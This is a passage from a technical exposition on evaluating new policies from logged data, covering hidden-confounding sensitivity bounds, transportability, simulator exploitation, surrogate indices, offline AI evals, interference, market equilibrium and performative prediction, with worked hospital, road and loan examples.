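A second test used one hour of Yahoo's randomised news log. Khan and colleagues discarded visits to imitate a policy that never showed the less promising stories to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that showed those stories to more users, and checked the results against the full random log. The outcome model alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than without a smoothness assumption, with the largest reduction for the policy closest to the logging policy. At larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped with the 95% confidence intervals from the random log.

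The method can't narrow the bounds in the original example, where nobody received treatment C. There is no case j to start from, so the program's value could still be anywhere between 0.475 and 0.975. An evaluator would need to assume instead that similar *actions* have similar outcomes. This is often reasonable for doses of one drug. In Go, however, moving a stone by one point can turn a win into a loss, so a realistic L would be too large to narrow the bounds much for a move like AlphaGo's 37th.

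Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, extend the approach to amounts of treatment, such as a policy that cuts everyone's exposure to certain pesticides. They compare each exposure that lacks overlap with a nearby one that has it. In simulations with a large reduction in exposure, standard 95% intervals contained the true value between 60% and 98% of the time, while theirs did so at least 95% of the time. Their intervals still contained it 97% of the time when they set L to half its true value and 93% of the time at a quarter, so setting L too low did less harm than in the yeast test. On real data about pesticides and high blood pressure in mothers, standard methods suggested a protective effect, but that conclusion no longer held once outcomes were allowed to vary even modestly beyond the exposures with overlap.

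### Limits on hidden confounding

Now return to the log without its severity column, in which every chart looks the same and half of the patients received each treatment. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) credits to a 2006 paper by Tan, limits how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced the doctors:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of B given the chart and the hidden factor) / (odds of B given the chart alone) ≤ Γ

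If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. Based on the chart alone, the odds of B were 1 to 1, but the true odds were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ = 4 is the smallest value that allows for severity.

With Γ = 4, each patient's true chance of receiving B was between 20% and 80%, so each patient on B has a true weight between 1.25 and 5. The 500 weights must add up to 1,000, because these patients stand in for the whole population. If every weight were 1.25, the total would be 625, leaving 375, which is enough to raise 100 of the weights to 5.

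The value of "always B" is highest if those 100 patients are all successes:

(100 × 5 + 195 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.744

It is lowest if they are all failures:

(295 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.369

The same steps give bounds of 0.5 and 0.875 for "always A". Each interval contains the true value, 0.725 for B and 0.65 for A, but the intervals overlap, so the administrator can't rank the treatments. This is still better than the raw averages, which gave the wrong order.

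The administrator could also ask how much hidden confounding would overturn A's apparent advantage. The two intervals first touch at Γ = 2.05, a threshold called the *design sensitivity*. If the doctors might have been acting on something that more than doubled the odds of treatment, the administrator can't conclude from the log that A is better. As Γ grows further, the intervals approach Manski's.

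### When hidden factors affect a sequence of decisions

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) defines Γ differently, following the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. It uses the ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients who have the same record but differ in the hidden factor. Severe patients in the hospital example had odds of 4 and mild ones 1/4, so severity counts as Γ = 16. A given Γ therefore means weaker confounding in this paper than in the hospital calculation above.

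They show that confounding compounds when it affects every decision. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and half of all patients are robust and will recover regardless, while the rest will never recover. Doctors can sense who is robust, and at each step they treat robust patients 59% of the time and the others 41%, which corresponds to Γ = 2. After ten decisions, robust patients are 32 times as likely as the others to have received treatment every time. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would estimate a recovery rate of 97% for "always treat" and 3% for "never treat".

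Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where a hidden factor affects only one known decision. For example, a doctor might decide whether to give antibiotics on arrival partly from unrecorded impressions, after which the staff follow a standard protocol. The simplest lower bound divides the weight of every good outcome by Γ and multiplies the weight of every bad one by Γ. This is too cautious, because the weights still have to average 1. Without that requirement, every success on B in the hospital example could have a weight of 5, and the upper limit for "always B" would be 147.5%. Their method finds the worst set of weights that still averages 1 by fitting a regression that penalises errors in one direction Γ times as heavily as in the other.

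One test of the new bounds used a simulator of sepsis treatment with up to five decisions per patient. It compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of patients with a favourable hidden factor and to 31% of the others, a difference corresponding to Γ = 5. This made antibiotics look more helpful than they were. Giving them at the start was still the better policy, and the new bounds supported that conclusion up to Γ = 5.6, compared with 1.75 for the simpler bound.

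The researchers knew which decision was confounded and how strongly, which a hospital wouldn't know. Even so, 5.6 is only slightly above 5. They also found that lack of overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions, and the AI Clinician's patients averaged more than that. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, the standard estimate favoured the worse of two policies. The new bounds at the true level of confounding, Γ = 2, showed that the hidden factor could explain the entire apparent benefit.

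Later researchers have tightened these bounds and extended them to more settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds for long sequences that are as narrow as the assumptions allow, provided the hidden factor does not carry over from one step to the next. This condition excludes a patient's lasting frailty, which a doctor is likely to notice. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) covers survival times, with bounds that can remain valid, though wider, when one of the fitted models is wrong. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) covers continuous treatments such as doses, and *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses a general model that includes both definitions of Γ as special cases.

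*Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) replaces Γ with the number of hidden types of people. Doctors may find it easier to say how many kinds of patient they distinguish than how far a hidden factor shifts the odds. But beyond a certain number of types, the bounds become a version of Manski's.

### Choosing when the intervals overlap

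The *maximin* rule chooses the option with the best worst case. For a severe patient, B has a known success rate of 50% and C could have any rate from 0% to 100%, so maximin chooses B. It would choose B however promising C looked, unless C's rate was shown to be above 50%. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that pure worst-case rules lead to trivial recommendations in problems like this.

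*Minimax regret* looks instead at how much the decision-maker could lose by choosing wrongly. If the hospital keeps severe patients on B, it could miss up to 50 percentage points of success, and if it switches them all to C, it could lose up to 50. Giving each treatment to half of them limits the possible loss to 25 points. In general, if A's value lies between L_A and U_A and B's between L_B and U_B, with the intervals overlapping, Manski gives the share of patients who should receive B as

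(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

In the hospital without severity records, this puts 32.5% of patients on B and the rest on A. If the hospital has to give everyone the same treatment, it chooses A under both maximin and minimax regret, although B is better. These rules limit how bad a mistake can be, but they can't replace the missing information.

Minimax regret can assign a surprisingly large share of patients to an untested treatment. If the current treatment succeeds in a share p of cases and nothing is known about the new one, the rule assigns a share 1 − p of patients to the new one. That share would be the same for a carefully designed drug and a random chemical. The rule therefore only makes sense if the interval already reflects everything the hospital can credibly assume about the drug. It also requires a known limit on the harm a policy might do. Without one, the policy's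 value has no lower bound and the possible regret is unlimited.

Splitting patients between treatments at random would also show the hospital how well C works. Randomising can be the best choice even without this benefit. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Stoye showed in 2012 that a planner using minimax regret should follow the estimate when the ambiguity is small compared with sampling error, randomise when it is larger, and ignore the data when it is severe. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) also finds that only randomised rules can achieve the lowest maximum regret once the ambiguity is large enough.

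### Who can justify the constants

Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing Γ by asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. An analyst can also remove a recorded factor from the charts and see how much the odds change. In the hospital, removing severity changes them by a factor of 4. This gives a sense of scale, but a doctor's unrecorded impression could influence the decision more than anything in the chart.

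The evaluator can get some evidence about L from the log by measuring how quickly outcomes change where there is overlap. Khan and colleagues treat the steepest change found there as a minimum for L, since outcomes might change faster elsewhere. Koo and colleagues use a similar figure, which they call "a benchmark rather than an estimate".

*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) shows how much freedom this leaves in choosing L. In its simulated example, L was about 5 when set to the 80th percentile of the observed slopes and about 14 when set to the 95th. The intervals reliably contained the true effect when L was 14 but could understate the uncertainty when L was 5. The paper also notes that any errors in the fitted outcome model carry over into Khan and colleagues' bounds.

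A company that wants its policy approved has a reason to choose small values for Γ or L, so reporting how large they can get before the conclusion fails is more informative. Khan and colleagues advise against fixing one value of L in advance. In their example, a Yahoo policy must achieve a click rate of at least 4.5%. Their bounds guarantee this if L is at most 0.5, and people who know the site can then argue about whether that limit on L is plausible.

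This works better for Γ than for L when a strategy is new. Γ describes how people made past decisions, and analysts can often ask those people. L describes how outcomes change in situations where nobody has tried the action, so an expert can rely only on experience of similar actions and has to judge which actions count as similar.

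## Causal knowledge in place of matching data

Limits on how fast outcomes can change give only a range for the value of an action that nobody in the log took. An evaluator who knows how the action produces its outcome can sometimes calculate a single value. This is easiest to see when the action is familiar and only the population is new.

### Moving results to another hospital

A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The original hospital's diagram has three arrows:

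- severity → treatment
- severity → recovery
- treatment → recovery

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph means claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another, and records of past decisions alone can't establish that.

The *do-operator*, written do(B), represents giving everyone treatment B, whatever the doctors would have chosen. In the diagram, it deletes every arrow that points to treatment. The success rate among patients whom doctors gave B, P(success | B), was 0.59, while the success rate if everyone received B, P(success | do(B)), would be 0.725.

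Suppose a second hospital, where 80% of patients are severe cases, is considering "always B". Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, represent differences between populations with *selection diagrams*, in which a marker S points to each variable whose mechanism may differ. Here S points only to severity. It has no arrow to recovery because we assume that equally ill patients on the same treatment would do equally well in both hospitals.

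Write P* for probabilities at the second hospital and z for severity. The value of "always B" there is

P*(success | do(B)) = Σ_z P*(success | do(B), z) P*(z | do(B))

= Σ_z P*(success | do(B), z) P*(z)

= Σ_z P(success | do(B), z) P*(z)

The first line splits the patients by severity. The second holds because treatment can't change how ill patients were on arrival, and the third because S has no arrow to recovery. The result is a *transport formula*, which combines success rates from one hospital with the patient mix of the other:

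0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59

"Always A" would be worth 0.50, so B is still the better treatment. The 0.59 equals the original hospital's raw average for B, which came from the same mix of patients.

Reweighting by the wrong variable gives a wrong answer. Suppose the first hospital ran a randomised trial of B that recorded how patients arrived but not how ill they were. As before, 90% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones come by ambulance. B then succeeds for 64% of ambulance patients and 89% of the others. At a third hospital, 80% of patients come by ambulance, and reweighting by arrival estimates the value of "always B" at 0.69. If the third hospital has the same mix of severe and mild patients as the first but offers free ambulances, the true value is 0.725. If more patients come by ambulance because 80% of them are severe cases, the true value is 0.59. The arrival records are the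 same in both cases, so the evaluator has to know why the populations differ.

### When no formula exists

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that some results can't be transported to a new population. In its simplest example, a hidden factor affects both treatment and recovery, and recovery may work differently in the new population.

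Suppose half of all people carry a gene that nobody records. Carriers always take a certain drug and other people never do. At the hospital that ran a trial, carriers recover only without the drug and everyone else recovers only with it. Nobody there recovers in ordinary practice, while in the randomised trial half of the patients given the drug recover, as do half of those not given it. At a new hospital, everyone recovers in ordinary practice. This could be because the gene has the opposite effect there, so that everyone happens to make the right choice, or because patients there recover whatever they take. Both explanations fit the trial and the ordinary records of both hospitals perfectly, but if everyone at the new hospital took the drug, half would recover under the first explanation and all would recover under the second.

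Either problem alone would be manageable. If there were no hidden factor, the new hospital's own records would be enough. If recovery worked the same way in both places and the gene were equally common, the trial result would apply there unchanged.

For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl provide an algorithm that finds either a transport formula or a structure in the diagram, called an *s-hedge*, that proves none exists. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships between variables, so further assumptions, such as additive effects, can make more results transportable. But the algorithm assumes the diagram is correct, so a missing arrow can produce a precise but wrong formula.

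### From new populations to new actions

The same reasoning can apply to a new action if it works through steps whose effects are known. Return to treatment C, which nobody in the log received. Suppose that in severe cases all three treatments work only by clearing bacteria from the blood by the second day. Patients whose blood clears recover 70% of the time, and the others 20%. B clears the blood of 60% of severe patients and A of 40%, which reproduces the success rates in the log:

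B: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50

A: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40

If a two-day study finds that C clears the blood of 90% of severe patients, C's predicted success rate in severe patients is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65. The program that gives B to mild patients and C to severe ones then has a value of 0.80. Without this knowledge, the value could be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.975.

The calculation requires evidence from a short study or laboratory work about how C affects the bacteria. It also assumes that C affects recovery in no other way, just as grouping actions by their features assumes that nothing else about them matters. Suppose C also damages the kidneys, which lowers its success rate by 20 points. Its true rate is then 45%, which is worse than B's. The mechanism explains A and B perfectly, but that does not rule out a side effect like this, because neither of them harms the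 kidneys.

### Simulators

AlphaGo's developers could test its strategies in simulated games because the rules of Go are a completely known mechanism. Ten thousand such games give a win rate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But the rules don't determine what the opponent will do, so games between copies of AlphaGo didn't measure how well it would play against Lee Sedol.

Most settings have no complete rules, so engineers fit a simulator, often called a *world model*, to the log and run the target policy inside it. Suppose doctors have given a drug in doses from 1 to 5, and the success rate rose steadily from 50% to 70%. A simulator that extends the straight line predicts 95% at a dose of 10, the largest available. In reality, that dose is toxic and only 30% of patients would recover. The error doesn't matter for a policy that stays within the doctors' range, but it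 will lead a program that searches for the dose with the highest predicted success to choose 10.

This is *model exploitation*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from logs, says that exploitation can make a policy perform much worse in reality than in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that a program learning only from a simulator cannot correct such mistakes by trial and error. A program that could act in the world would try the dose and see the result. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still calls exploitation a central concern and warns that a model that predicts accurately is not necessarily the best one for learning a policy. Accuracy on held-out records mostly measures how well the simulator predicts the old policy's results.

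Errors also accumulate over time. If each simulated step has a 2% chance of departing seriously from reality, only 36% of 50-step simulations will avoid a serious departure. Shorter simulations are more accurate, but they can't evaluate a plan whose benefits appear only at step 50.

One common defence is to estimate where the simulator is uncertain and penalise policies that enter those areas. This reduces exploitation by discouraging unfamiliar strategies, so it gives little information about how well those strategies would work. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the simulator using people's judgements about which simulated sequences look more realistic, concentrating on the areas where the simulator is most uncertain. The method reduced exploitation in several simple test environments. It relies on people's strong intuitions about physics, and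 they may have none about how a disease or an economy would respond to an untried strategy.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Sometimes people have already taken the new action, but the outcome that matters is years away. The calculation for treatment C suggests a solution, which is to measure an early effect and use older records to predict what will follow from it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, develop this into a general method that uses two datasets:

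1. In older records, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from early measures, such as employment in the first year and a half.
2. In a new experiment, use the model to predict each participant's late outcome from the same early measures. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction for treated and untreated participants.

The method assumes that there is no hidden confounding in the experiment. It also assumes *surrogacy*, which means that the action affects the late outcome only through the early measures:

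Y ⊥ D | M, X

Here Y is the late outcome, D the action, M the early measures and X the context. The third assumption, *comparability*, is that the early measures predict the late outcome the same way in both datasets. Analysts can't test these assumptions with the two datasets, because neither records both the action and the late outcome.

Surrogacy can fail even if the early measures capture everything the action does. For example, people with more free time may use a website more both this week and next year, so older records would exaggerate how much boosting this week's use raises next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can make an action look good for long-term retention when it is harmful.

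Athey and colleagues tested their index using nine years of data on participants in a Californian job programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial with 5,445 people found that the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other places. From the first six quarters of Riverside data, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early gain would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded.

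This is an encouraging result, but the early measures included employment itself, and the first six of the 36 quarters were part of the outcome being predicted. The predicted gain also depended on how long the researchers waited, rising from 1.1 points with one quarter of data to 4.2 with three. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested several versions of the method on nine long trials in developing countries. The estimates were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped. An index that misses benefits can also miss harms, so its estimates aren't a safe lower bound for a new strategy.

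Athey and colleagues give an example of how a new action can make the index inaccurate. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in buying. A misleading advertisement can attract many more clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks would predict sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce the error. They also show that if the action changes the late outcome by at most c among people with the same early measures, the true effect is within c of the estimate, provided the other assumptions hold. For a strategy that works in an unfamiliar way, the older records don't show how large c is.

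*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned about this problem. The experts largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. One exception was at Facebook, which removed some of its penalties for low-quality content for a random group of users. Most measures of their activity were higher after a month but lower after two years.

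The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same kind as those it came from. One described how a company might find that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise day-7 activity in a way that breaks its connection to day-60 activity. Overlap is a problem here too, because companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early and so have few long-term results from them.

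### Replacing online tests with offline ones

Companies that build AI products face a similar choice. They can test a change offline in hours by scoring the system's answers to a fixed set of prompts, often with an AI judge, or test it online with real users, which may take weeks. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a post on Spotify's engineering blog, Schultzberg asks when the offline test is enough. The accompanying paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), argues that a company needs to know whether the changes that raised the offline score most also helped users most, and that checking whether the judge agrees with human graders is not enough.

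Noise can hide this relationship. In Schultzberg's example, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true online effects, but the company sees only estimates of both. Real differences account for 80% of the variation in the offline estimates and 50% of the variation in the online ones. A naive calculation therefore finds

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.24

and concludes that the offline test explains only 24%. Subtracting the known measurement noise from the observed variation recovers the 60%. These are assumed numbers chosen to illustrate the method, not measurements from Spotify.

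Even with a 60% relationship, most decisions need an online test. Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk that a change it releases doesn't help users, and the same risk that a change it rejects would have helped. In the example, it should release a change if the offline score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject it if the score falls by at least 3.02. These thresholds decide 20% of cases, and the other 80% need an online test.

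Bias in the judge is harder to correct than noise. Schultzberg calculates that if an AI judge is 3 points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Using more prompts reduces the noise in this estimate but doesn't remove the bias. Combining different kinds of change can also mislead. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which offline results have no predictive value within either group, yet appear to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined.

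Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was clicks. After correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline untested, so it sent all 183 to online tests. The ratings and the outcome measured different things, so the weak relationship is little evidence about offline tests designed to predict clicks.

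Once a company starts releasing changes based on offline scores alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. The relationship between offline scores and effects on users could weaken without any sign in the remaining online tests. Schultzberg recommends running online tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip them.

According to Schultzberg, the rule's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. In the fitted model, the risk of releasing a change keeps falling as its offline gain rises. A change with a larger offline gain than any past change would therefore look the safest, even though the company has no record of how users respond to anything like it.

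## When deploying a policy changes the outcomes

Estimates from logged data can be wrong even when overlap holds, there is no hidden confounding and the population stays the same, because deploying a policy can change the outcomes that the same actions lead to. Suppose a navigation app assigns every driver in a town to one of two roads. The main road always takes 20 minutes. The side road takes 10 + 30s minutes when a share s of drivers use it. The app sends a random 5% of drivers down the side road, so their trips take 11.5 minutes.

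An evaluator uses this log to estimate the average trip time under a policy of sending everyone by the side road. Every driver had the same known 5% chance of taking the side road, so importance sampling gives each logged side-road trip a weight of 20. Importance sampling, an outcome model and the doubly robust estimator all give 11.5 minutes, but the trip would take 40 minutes if the app sent everyone that way.

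| Share on the side road | Side-road trip (minutes) | Average trip, both roads (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 (if one driver tried it) | 20.00 |
| 5% | 11.5 | 19.58 |
| 10% | 13 | 19.30 |
| 16.7% | 15 | 19.17 |
| 20% | 16 | 19.20 |
| 33.3% | 20 | 20.00 |
| 100% | 40 | 40.00 |

All three estimators assume that an action's average outcome doesn't depend on how many other people receive the same action.

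### When cases affect each other

*Interference* means that one case's outcome depends on the actions taken in other cases. A driver's potential outcome is then Y(a₁, …, aₙ) instead of Y(a), with one entry for each driver's road. With 1,000 drivers and two roads, each driver has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential outcomes. *Degree of Interference* (2022) cites Basse and Airoldi's point that causal inference is impossible in this situation without assumptions about the structure of the interference.

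An *exposure mapping* is one such assumption. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) defines it as a function that reduces everyone's actions to the part that matters for one person, called that person's exposure. Common choices in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) include the share of a person's neighbours who receive the treatment, and weighted versions in which some neighbours count for more. In the road example, a driver's exposure consists of the driver's own road and the value of s.

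Aronow and Samii weight each outcome by the inverse of the probability of its exposure. The mapping must include everything that affects the outcome, and every exposure must have some chance of occurring. The app's log contains drivers who shared the side road with 5% of the traffic but none who shared it with all of the traffic, so overlap holds for the actions but not for the exposures.

Even when every exposure is possible, the weights can be enormous. Suppose a vaccine works best if a person's five closest contacts also receive it, and a trial vaccinates a random 10% of people. The chance that someone and all five contacts are vaccinated is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the trial instead vaccinates a random 10% of groups, and all six people belong to the same group, the chance is 10%.

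Randomising whole groups identifies the average outcome when everyone receives the treatment and when nobody does, provided the groups don't affect each other. If many separate towns each had the same two roads, an evaluator could send everyone by the side road in some towns and nobody in others, and would find average travel times of 40 and 20 minutes. But this wouldn't separate the effect of a driver's own road from the effect of the other drivers.

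Aronow and Samii build on a two-stage design, studied by Hudgens and Halloran in 2008, that can separate the effect of a person's own treatment from the effect of how many others are treated. Researchers randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, then randomly choose the people within it. Suppose side-road trips take 11.5 minutes in towns that send 5% of drivers by the side road and 25 minutes in towns that send 50%. The extra traffic then adds 13.5 minutes to a side-road trip. Comparing the two roads within each town shows that the side road is 8.5 minutes faster than the main road at 5% and 5 minutes slower at 50%. Such designs are less precise, because a hundred thousand drivers in a hundred towns provide closer to a hundred observations than a hundred thousand.

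### When prices and competitors adjust

In a market, people who never meet can affect each other through prices, so there may be no separate groups to randomise. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, instead treat prices as the exposure. They assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and on market prices, which settle where supply equals demand.

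Suppose a coupon takes $1 off each unit of some food, and the average shopper buys four units. At fixed prices, the coupon is worth about $4 to its holder. If every shopper had one, demand at the old price would exceed supply by 12 units per 100 shoppers. If each $1 rise in price narrows this gap by 16 units, the price rises by $0.75. That costs the average shopper $3, so the net gain is $1 per shopper.

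A trial that gave coupons to a random half of shoppers would still find a difference of about $4, because both halves would pay the same higher price. To estimate the $3 this trial misses, Munro and colleagues propose adding small random fees or discounts to people's trades and measuring how supply, demand and outcomes respond to price. *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) also uses prices as the exposure, in a method for deciding which groups should receive a treatment such as a coupon.

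The difference can be large. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy for American college tuition. With wages fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3%. Once wages could adjust, it rose by only 0.46%, because having more graduates lowers their wages and makes college less attractive. These figures come from a model, but the gap remained large under several alternative assumptions. The simulated subsidy also changed the wages of people whose schooling stayed the same, so they could not serve as an unaffected comparison group.

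People may also behave differently because they expect a different policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that economic models fitted to past data consist of people's decision rules. The best decision rule depends on the policies people expect, so changing the policy changes the model. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

One of his examples concerns inflation. Sellers see the price of their own product before they know the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes the rise for higher demand for that product and produces more. Suppose that

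output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation, output is 1% above trend in years when inflation is 4%. If inflation rose to 6% permanently, people would come to expect 6%, and output would return to trend. An economist who extrapolated from the stable pattern in past data might instead predict that output would stay 2% above trend.

Lucas stressed that a model's success at short-term forecasting is not evidence that it can compare policies. The inflation model forecasts well as long as the old policy continues. He thought economists might be able to predict a policy's effects if the government adopted it as an announced, well-understood rule. They would do this by estimating how behaviour had varied with past rules, which requires data from several policies. A longer log from one policy is not enough. Competitors adapt too, which is one reason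 trading strategies can stop working after they are published.

### When people respond to the rule itself

A *performative effect* is a change in people, markets or data caused by deploying a policy. Price changes are one kind, but people can also respond directly to a prediction or a rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes the customer more likely to default. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) argues for detecting such effects by deliberately changing predictions and checking whether the outcomes change.

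Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a policy with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the policy's loss on case z. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

It is *performatively stable* if no other policy would have a lower loss on the data from its own deployment:

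θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The two roads show that a stable policy and an optimal policy can differ. When a third of drivers use the side road, both roads take 20 minutes, so an evaluator using the log would see no reason to move anyone. That policy is stable, but the average trip is no shorter than if nobody used the side road. The optimal policy sends a sixth of drivers by the side road, for an average of 19.17 minutes. The side road then takes only 15 minutes, so an evaluator who assumed the logged times would stay the same would send more drivers there and make the average trip longer.

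*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a policy is stable if the data it produces can't show that the policy is suboptimal. Whether the policy is optimal depends on the data that other policies would have produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) also distinguishes stability from optimality in this way.

Companies often respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing the best policy for the latest data, deploying it and repeating. If the navigation app did this, it would first send everyone by the side road, because 11.5 minutes is less than 20. The side road would then take 40 minutes, so the app would send nobody that way. Once the side road had emptied, the app would send everyone there again.

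Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times the previous change, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a stable model. In the road example, the loss is linear in the share of drivers the app assigns to the side road, so γ is 0 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

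Even a performatively optimal model may be undesirable. In another of their examples, the chance of an outcome shifts partway towards the model's prediction. With moderate settings (μ = ε = 0.2 in their notation), the stable model predicts 75% for one group, and the outcome occurs 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the outcome occurs 77% of the time. The optimal model has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes people's outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict, much as a bank could improve its measured accuracy by causing defaults.

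### Loan applicants who adapt

Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, study people who change their finances to qualify for a loan. They would make different changes under a new lending rule, so the distribution of contexts depends on the policy. A log of final applications isn't enough to predict these changes, because someone who paid off debts to qualify looks the same as someone who never had any.

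In their set-up, the bank records each applicant's original details before revealing anything about its rule. A rejected applicant receives several suggested changes, along with the chance of approval after each, and may reapply. The applicant chooses whichever option, including no change, has the highest value of

chance of approval − α × effort

The bank knows how much effort each change takes, but not α, which measures how much the applicant minds effort. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of approval and could raise it to 50% with 1 unit of effort or 70% with 3 units. If the applicant chooses the 50% option, α is between 0.1 and 0.3. From many such choices, the bank estimates how α varies between people and predicts their responses to a different rule. It then uses these predictions in a doubly robust estimator.

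The estimate converges to the true value if the model of applicants' responses is correct and either the outcome model is correct or there is overlap. The response model assumes that α follows a log-normal distribution for applicants with the same details, that each change takes everyone the same effort, and that applicants consider only the suggested changes. The method also assumes that applicants don't affect each other and that there is no hidden confounding, so someone who pays off debts to qualify must be as good a borrower, on average, as anyone else with the same final record. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that strategic behaviour can violate this condition.

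In simulations with 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, the error shrank towards zero as the log grew. The same happened with applicant details based on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, which the researchers extended with 200,000 artificial records. In both tests they simulated the applicants' responses and the bank's profits, so the results don't show whether real applicants behave as the model assumes. For comparison, they ran the same estimator with deliberately wrong values for the distribution of α, and its estimates remained wrong even in large logs.

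In another test, 1,000 applicants ignored the suggestions and changed their details at random. The resulting bias faded as the log grew, but the number of these applicants stayed fixed, so they made up a shrinking share of the total. If their share stayed constant, the bias might not fade.

### One program in many copies

A single driver who adopts a new rule barely affects anyone else's trip, but a company can switch millions of users to a new AI program in a day. Heckman and colleagues warn that a policy's effects on a few people may not hold for a whole economy. Their warning is especially relevant here because the logged decisions may come from a time when almost nobody used the program.

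Copies of one program can also make the same choice at the same time. Suppose 1,000 drivers independently take the side road on 10% of days. The side road then takes about 13 minutes, and the average trip takes 19.3. Suppose instead that all 1,000 follow copies of a program that sends everyone by the side road on a randomly chosen 10% of days. Each driver's chance of taking the side road is still 10%, so every importance weight is 1 and the estimate is still 19.3 minutes. The true average is 22 minutes, because everyone takes the side road on the same days. The weights compare the two policies one decision at a time, so they don't account for whether the decisions coincide.

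Identical copies also share weaknesses. If an applicant finds a way to fool a lending program, the same trick may work at every bank that uses the program. A log of decisions by many different loan officers contains little evidence about how applicants would respond if one trick could work at many banks.

### What gradual rollout can reveal

A company can instead release a program to a growing share of users. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of a LinkedIn experiment that reaches 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days. A gradual release limits early harm, and choosing the users at random provides overlap. It can also reveal interference that would not show up in a log collected at one fixed share. On the side road, trips would lengthen from 11.5 minutes at 5% to 16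 minutes at 20%.

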